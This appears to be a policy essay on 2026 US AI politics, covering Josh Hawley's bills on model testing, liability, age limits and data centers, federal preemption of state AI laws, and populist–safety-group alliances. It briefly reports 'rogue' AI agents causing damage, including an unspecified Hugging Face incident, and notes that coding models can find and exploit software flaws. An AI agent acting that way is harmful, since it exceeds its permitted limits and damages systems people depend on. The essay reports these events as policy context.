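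*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released on December 4, 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives details of how the company trains its models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Grok 4, which Musk's xAI released in July 2025, used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold in S. 2938. The bill would make xAI hand over the details of that older model but exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released the following year.

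Anthropic did not say which of its models were above the threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that several Opus models were below it and that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful, were above it. If so, the Act would still cover the company's most powerful models. Outside estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI had estimated Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 but called the figure speculative and thought the true number was probably between half the threshold and twice it. The energy secretary would have to rely on the company's own count to know whether the law applied.

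Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion about regulation. He said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 instead, and McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do. The lower threshold would cover more of the important models, but also some obsolete ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.4 × 10^25.

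Hawley and Blumenthal evidently foresaw part of the problem, because their bill requires the department's plan for permanent oversight to account for improvements in efficiency. The secretary could also propose a new definition at any time, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which ordinarily needs the president's signature too. This protects companies from an overeager official, but it leaves a slow legislature to approve updates to a number that changes quickly.

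### The fight for a vote

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938. They said swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had just warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax, and wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

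Trump's objection is hard to reconcile with the libertarian one, since the same rule can hardly ruin the leading companies and also protect them from competition. Neither objection applies very well to S. 2938. Copying files for the Department of Energy costs little compared with training a frontier model, and few start-ups can afford to train one above the threshold. But the bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, so a small firm that adapted a large, freely available model could owe the government the same information as the company that built it, and face the same minimum fine.

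If officials held the weights of every leading American model in one place, there would also be a risk of theft, which the bill does not address. People worried about China have more reason to object to that risk than to a few weeks of paperwork.

### Liability

In 2023 Hawley asked why people should not be allowed to sue AI companies. He followed up in September 2025 by introducing the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The bill would class AI systems as products, which would bring them under product liability law, where an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product. Hawley's office compared AI systems to a toy car. If the car breaks and hurts a child, the parents can sue the manufacturer. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

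The comparison is only partly helpful, because a toy with a weak axle is weak for every child, while a chatbot gives each user a different answer, partly because of what the user typed. A jury would have to decide whether one terrible reply shows a bad design. Courts have started to face such questions without the bill. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her son's suicide. Under a federal statute, other families would not have to argue state by state about whether software is a product.

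Hawley made the argument again on September 30, 2026, when he chaired a hearing on rogue agents. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, and he argued that if a recklessly made agent crashed a hospital emergency room, its makers should be responsible. He had also opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Altman declined to attend the hearing. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that it was working with members of both parties on safety legislation, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

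Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law could already do a good deal, since injured people can sue under state law and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. He still wanted Congress to impose strict liability on AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful. He thought criminal law posed a particular difficulty, because hacking offences often require proof of intent, a requirement lawmakers wrote with human culprits in mind.

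The AI Agent Accountability Act tries to deal with that difficulty by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill around the time of the hearing. The person who runs an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage. The developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, 葉 reported, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

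Nearly every strong coding model can now find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a developer could rarely claim not to know that its model might do so. Most cases would depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. Courts often decide that question in lawsuits, but it is a vague standard for sending an engineer to prison. The standard is especially hard to meet for companies that publish their models' weights, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading a model. A court that required safeguards users could not remove would in effect forbid open release.

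### China, and an export ban

At the hearing, Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said the United States must not fall behind, and Rick Scott of Florida said much the same. The White House's alternative was a set of safety commitments that AI executives had signed there the day before, which Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

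Hawley also sees China as an enemy and wants to weaken its AI industry directly. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed Silicon Valley with a cheap and capable model, he introduced a bill to separate the two countries' AI industries. It would have banned Americans from exporting AI technology to China, importing Chinese AI, investing in it or doing research with Chinese institutions. It has not become law either.

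The bill lets Hawley reply consistently to Ernst and Scott that the government can restrain American companies if it also stops them from helping their Chinese rivals. That reply depends on the ban working, but China has capable engineers and its own chip industry, and a ban cannot take back what those engineers already know. Critics noticed that the import clause might have made it a crime to download DeepSeek's model, which would have cut American researchers off from a rival they needed to study.

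### Consent and reporting

Two more of Hawley's 2025 bills address how AI companies use people's data and work, and how they affect jobs. In July he and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It is based on data consent, the principle that a company must get a person's agreement before using their information or work. Townhall reported that the bill would let anyone sue a company that exploited their personal data or copyrighted writing without clear consent, and would require a company asking for consent to name every third party that would see the data. Hawley said AI companies were "robbing the American people blind".

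A novelist with a publisher could easily use such a law. But the web holds billions of pages by people nobody can find, and requiring everyone's permission would favour companies that already own large archives or can buy access to them. The warning about entrenching incumbents is therefore stronger against this bill than against S. 2938. That June, federal judges in California had ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training a model on copyrighted books could count as fair use, which needs no permission. Congress could change that, but has not passed the bill.

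The layoffs bill, which Hawley introduced in November 2025 with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many jobs they had cut, created or left unfilled because of AI. The department would publish the totals. The bill would not restrict AI, but it would supply evidence for the claim on which the populists' economic argument most depends, that AI will destroy jobs faster than people can find new ones. The figures could mislead, because a chief executive who wants to impress investors may attribute cuts to AI when the cause was a bad year, and one who fears a boycott may blame a bad year for cuts that AI caused. The bill has not passed.

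### Age limits

Hawley has had more success with child safety. In August 2025, a day after Reuters published the Meta rules that had allowed "sensual" chats with children, he opened an inquiry and demanded the company's drafts and the names of those responsible. A month later he held a hearing where bereaved parents testified, including the father of the boy in the ChatGPT case and the mother who had sued Character.AI.

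The *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, or GUARD Act, followed in October. It would set a minimum age of 18 for using AI companions. Its twenty sponsors ranged from Durbin to the conservative Republicans Mike Lee and Tom Cotton. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously at the end of April 2026. "No amount of profit justifies the destruction of our families," Hawley said there, according to Medill (2026), a student news service at Northwestern University. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, which allows a vote but does not guarantee one.

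Hawley's original bill would have frozen every chatbot account in the country until the user proved their age, even if they only wanted help with a spreadsheet. The committee's version requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions, which it defines as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional exchange. They must also show affection, take part in emotional disclosures, or adopt a persona and present themselves as a character or a sentient being. All chatbots would still have to tell users that they are not human. The committee also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 for each offence. Offences include offering a chatbot with reckless disregard for the fact that it pushes children towards suicide or engages them in sexual conduct.

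Before the vote, NetChoice, a technology trade group, had objected that the bill would make companies collect sensitive documents in "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals", Roll Call reported. The amended bill reduces that danger. An app store or a phone's operating system could confirm a user's age, so a chatbot company need not see a passport, and the company would have to delete the data once it no longer needed them. But adults who confide in an AI companion would still have to prove their age to somebody, and some would rather stay anonymous because of what they confide.

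Critics object on free-speech grounds that age checks burden adults who want to read or say lawful things. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. The ruling helps Hawley, but it concerned sexual material that the state may keep from children. Much of what a companion chatbot writes is ordinary conversation, and the courts have not yet decided how far the Constitution protects it.

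The narrower definition also leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT is a companion. It is sold as a general assistant, yet the parents who testified say that their son confided in it. If a court decided that such exchanges made it a companion, most of its users would have to prove their age after all. Otherwise, the ban would not stop teenagers from using the product in one of Hawley's leading examples, although the bill's disclosure rules and its fines over sexual content, suicide and violence would still apply. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age checks and blanket bans. That would avoid the problem of definition, but it depends on parents knowing that their child has an account.

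### Data centers

Hawley's most recent proposals concern data centers. In February 2026 he and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own source of power, so that other customers do not pay for it, and to disclose how much they use. Trump is closer to Hawley on data centers than on testing or liability. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), Trump said he would have signed a similar bill from Jon Husted that made technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment they needed. Husted's bill stalled in the Senate.

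After Republicans did badly in the November midterms, Hawley urged his colleagues to act before they lost their majority, and called for a moratorium on building or approving data centers. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the American left, had already proposed one. The objection about China is much stronger against a moratorium, because a long enough one would limit the computing power available to every American company and to the armed forces, however safe their models were.

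The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley was right about the cost to households but that a national halt was "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan would make developers pay for the extra power and equipment they need, much as the GRID Act would. A moratorium makes more sense if Hawley also wants to slow AI itself, as his speeches suggest, but he may lose partners over it. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local moratoriums, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wants one for his state. Blumenthal, who worked with Hawley on most of these bills, had not publicly called for a total moratorium.

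## The fight over state AI laws and the alliance with AI safety groups

While Hawley's bills waited in Congress, state legislatures passed their own AI laws, on subjects such as deepfakes, children's chatbots, hiring software and the most powerful models. Since 2025 the large technology companies and the White House have wanted the federal government to override many of those laws. Like most Democrats and the AI safety groups, the populists have resisted this, and they now work with some of the safety groups.

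### One national rule or fifty

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes a valid federal statute supreme over any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify which state laws it means to displace, or a court can find that a state law obstructs a federal one. Congress can set a "floor", a minimum that states may exceed, or a "ceiling" that stops them from going further.

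The best argument for a federal ceiling on state AI rules is that a company usually trains one model and offers it everywhere. Because it can't easily build a separate version for each state, the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Tracking fifty sets of rules is hardest for start-ups without a legal department. Trump also argues that so many different rules would hurt the country in its race with China, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

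The weight of this argument depends on whether the state laws conflict. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A company can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. It would struggle to obey both laws if one state required hiring software to correct for differences between racial groups and another forbade the software to consider race at all. The argument is therefore stronger against some state laws than others, and it doesn't by itself justify suspending all of them.

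Bannon and Mike Davis, a Republican lawyer who runs a group that campaigns for Trump's judicial nominees, call preemption "AI amnesty". Their argument goes like this:

1. Congress has passed almost nothing on AI.
2. For most harms, the only rules written specifically for AI are therefore the states'.
3. Preemption without a federal replacement would remove those rules and put nothing in their place.

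The companies would then be free of nearly all AI law. The first claim was close to true in 2025, when the main exception was a new federal statute against publishing intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. "Amnesty" is still an exaggeration, because laws against fraud or negligence don't need to mention AI to cover it. But the argument is a reasonable objection to any proposal that removes state rules first and promises federal ones later.

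### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws.

Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but limits a bill to taxes and spending. A plain ban on state laws fitted those limits badly, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on funding. Under the Senate version, Insurance Journal reported, only states that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. But in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of holding $42 billion in existing broadband money hostage.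 An even share of the smaller fund would be $10 million a state, which California or Texas could easily turn down, but few governors could have given up their share of $42 billion.

Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the moratorium, which was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Cantwell's office counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation as opponents.

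At the end of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, one of the four Republican senators who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. It cut the ban to five years and let states continue to protect children online and artists' voices, but only through laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Any company that disliked a child-safety law could have gone to court to argue that the burden was undue, so the exemption was much weaker than it first appeared.

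Bannon and Davis attacked the deal and urged Bannon's audience to call their senators. Blackburn withdrew in less than 24 hours. In a July 1 floor speech, quoted in Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she listed AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and said, "you know who has passed it? It is our states." It is unclear how much the calls influenced her, since child-safety campaigners and Nashville's musicians were also pressing her and she was returning to a position she had held for weeks. Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse.

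Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 before dawn on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

That number probably greatly overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption, although people often cite it as proof that almost every senator was opposed. Cruz himself voted to strike the measure, even though he had championed it and went on working for preemption afterwards. Once the compromise had failed, a senator who favoured it gained nothing by defending it on the record. The count of early Republican opponents is more informative. The Democratic caucus had 47 members, so if all of them had voted to strike along with the four Republicans, the amendment would have passed by 51 to 49. If Blackburn had kept to her deal and nobody else had changed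 sides, the vote would have been tied and the amendment would have failed, so her reversal may well have decided the outcome.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance of passing if they are attached to it. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to add preemption to the bill, and Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state systems. Hawley, Bannon and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected, as did many Democrats. Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December.

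On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so it can't repeal a state law. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts.

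The federal government can sue a state without an executive order, but it needs a legal ground and a judge who accepts it. There is no broad federal AI statute for a state law to contradict, so the government's lawyers have to rely on constitutional principles, such as the limits on a state's power over commerce in the rest of the country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The government's power to withhold money is also limited, because Congress controls spending and an agency can add only the conditions that a statute allows. Even so, a poor state may change its law to avoid a dispute over its grant.

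Six months later, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court under the order or withholding funds. Broadband Breakfast, however, describes a Justice Department suit over Colorado's 2024 AI law, alongside one by Musk's xAI. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes preemption, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, although the state's Democratic governor had doubts about the original law from the day he signed it.

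Other states were not deterred. ABC News reported that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. With almost no dissent, Illinois passed a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a policy statement that federal law already preempts state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out an agency's view, and courts don't have to accept it.

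### Trading state laws for federal duties

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Later proposals in Congress offered more in return for overriding state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and leading members of both parties criticised it.

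Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would not affect child protection, general laws or rules for businesses that only use AI. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan went further and called for a federal floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Somebody would have to decide what "stricter" means when, for example, a state demands more audits than the federal law but allows more time to report an incident.

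In the Senate, Cruz negotiated with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could have blocked a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care. In exchange, the bill would have overridden state AI laws.

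This bargain is harder for the populists to reject than the 2025 moratorium was. The "amnesty" argument is against removing state laws in return for nothing, and here the populists would get a federal power to stop dangerous models, which Hawley's testing bill, S. 2938, doesn't include. But they would have to trust the president's own officials to use that power, whereas a state attorney general can act against a company without the White House's permission.

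The talks had stalled by September 29. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again with a Democratic House. Any new bill must also get past Trump's veto. Londono (2026), writing from a libertarian position in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, welcomes this as a reason to keep regulation light.

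### From New Orleans to a shared stage

The alliance with AI safety groups became more organised in early January 2026, when about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Safety advocates had sent the invitations without telling anyone who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union officials, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Future of Life Institute published the resulting text on March 4 in a press release datelined New Orleans, which seems to be why some accounts place the meeting in March. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, says the coalition had already gathered in New Orleans to ratify the text after several drafting workshops.

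*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. Its preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and the declaration rejects legal personhood for AI. Both positions could have come from *War Room*. Other provisions, such as liability for developers, overlap with Hawley's bills. The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The signatories include Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

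The most radical clause would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The clause doesn't define superintelligence or specify who would decide whether scientists agree. That vagueness helped to gather signatures. Mustafa Suleyman, who set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in 2025, signed the same text as Bannon. Suleyman could expect his own work to meet the conditions, while Bannon could treat them as a permanent ban. A legislator turning the clause into law would have to choose between these interpretations.

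In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, among them Bannon, signed a letter asking him to require testing and government approval before companies deploy potentially dangerous models. Humans First, the campaign group led by the Tea Party organiser Amy Kremer, organised the letter, which compared frontier AI to aviation and nuclear systems. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval. Their reluctance is understandable, because once the government can refuse a model, it takes some responsibility for every model it lets through, and an administration could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. But the power to refuse a model would also let a testing agency act on what it finds.

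On September 15, Bannon spoke after Bernie Sanders at a "Pro-Human Assembly" that the Future of Life Institute had organised in Washington. Both attacked the power of technology companies, but they disagreed on how to deal with China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and deny the party American chips (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

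These remedies conflict. A treaty needs China's consent and a way for each side to check the other's compliance, and China has less reason to agree while the United States is trying to cripple its industry. Bannon could answer that a country short of chips has more reason to bargain, but he would then have to offer to lift the quarantine in return for a pause, which would contradict his speech. The two men can still support the same bill on testing or liability at home. They are likely to disagree over what would stop China from going ahead, a question Trump constantly raises.

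### Is Humans First a grassroots group?

Accelerationists call Humans First "astroturf", meaning a donor-funded campaign presented as a popular movement. They have good evidence about its origins. Allen told Transformer that he began discussing the group in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026. The Center incubated the group and lent it money, which it had not repaid by that summer. Kremer would not say how much it had borrowed. The Center had received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation rooted in effective altruism and funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

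The group began as nonpartisan, with a left wing and a right wing. In April 2026, a month after its public launch, it became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. She said that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Allen, who wanted a movement outside the parties, left the group. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes the line "You can change the wrapper on a product" from Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer and adviser to a pro-Trump technology group, who thought the change was cosmetic.

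Kremer denies outside direction. She told the Washington Examiner that she had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. Even if all of this is true, there is still the loan, and a group that owes its founder money isn't fully independent of it. But the programme Humans First published in October doesn't look like one that effective altruists would have written. It calls for visa restrictions as well as export controls (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Bannon has wanted visa restrictions for years, while AI safety organisations have no obvious use for them and often recruit abroad.

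The protests are better evidence of popular feeling than Kremer's assurances, but weaker evidence than their number suggests. The group reportedly held 142 events on its national day of protest in July. Transformer's reporter saw the one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and then marched through flooding rain. If the other events were about the same size, a little over 4,000 people took part nationwide, which is small for a national movement but hard to fake. The Kenilworth protesters had been fighting a local data center before Humans First arrived, and those who spoke to the reporter knew little about the group beyond its name.

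Donors helped to create the organisation, but not the anger it was trying to draw on. That anger was mostly about data centers, and the group's tour bus carried the name "Data Center Revolt". People who protest against a noisy data center may have no opinion on whether Washington should license frontier models, so Kremer's claim to speak for ordinary conservatives is stronger on data centers than on licensing. Her critics also have wealthy backers. Leading the Future, the political committee whose advocacy arm Nathan Leamer helps run, has money from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

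### Trump's reply

Kremer told Transformer that she knew "the president can be moved on issues". Trump posted on September 14, the day before Bannon and Sanders appeared together, that AI takeover was a "HOAX". He was responding to calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk for more government oversight, but his posts also rejected much of what his own allies had requested in May. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

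Trump's posts were not entirely consistent. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. He evidently accepts that a model can be dangerous enough for the government to step in. He and the letter's signatories disagree about whether it should do so under a standing law or at the president's discretion. Safeguards that rely on the president's discretion depend on who holds the office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.
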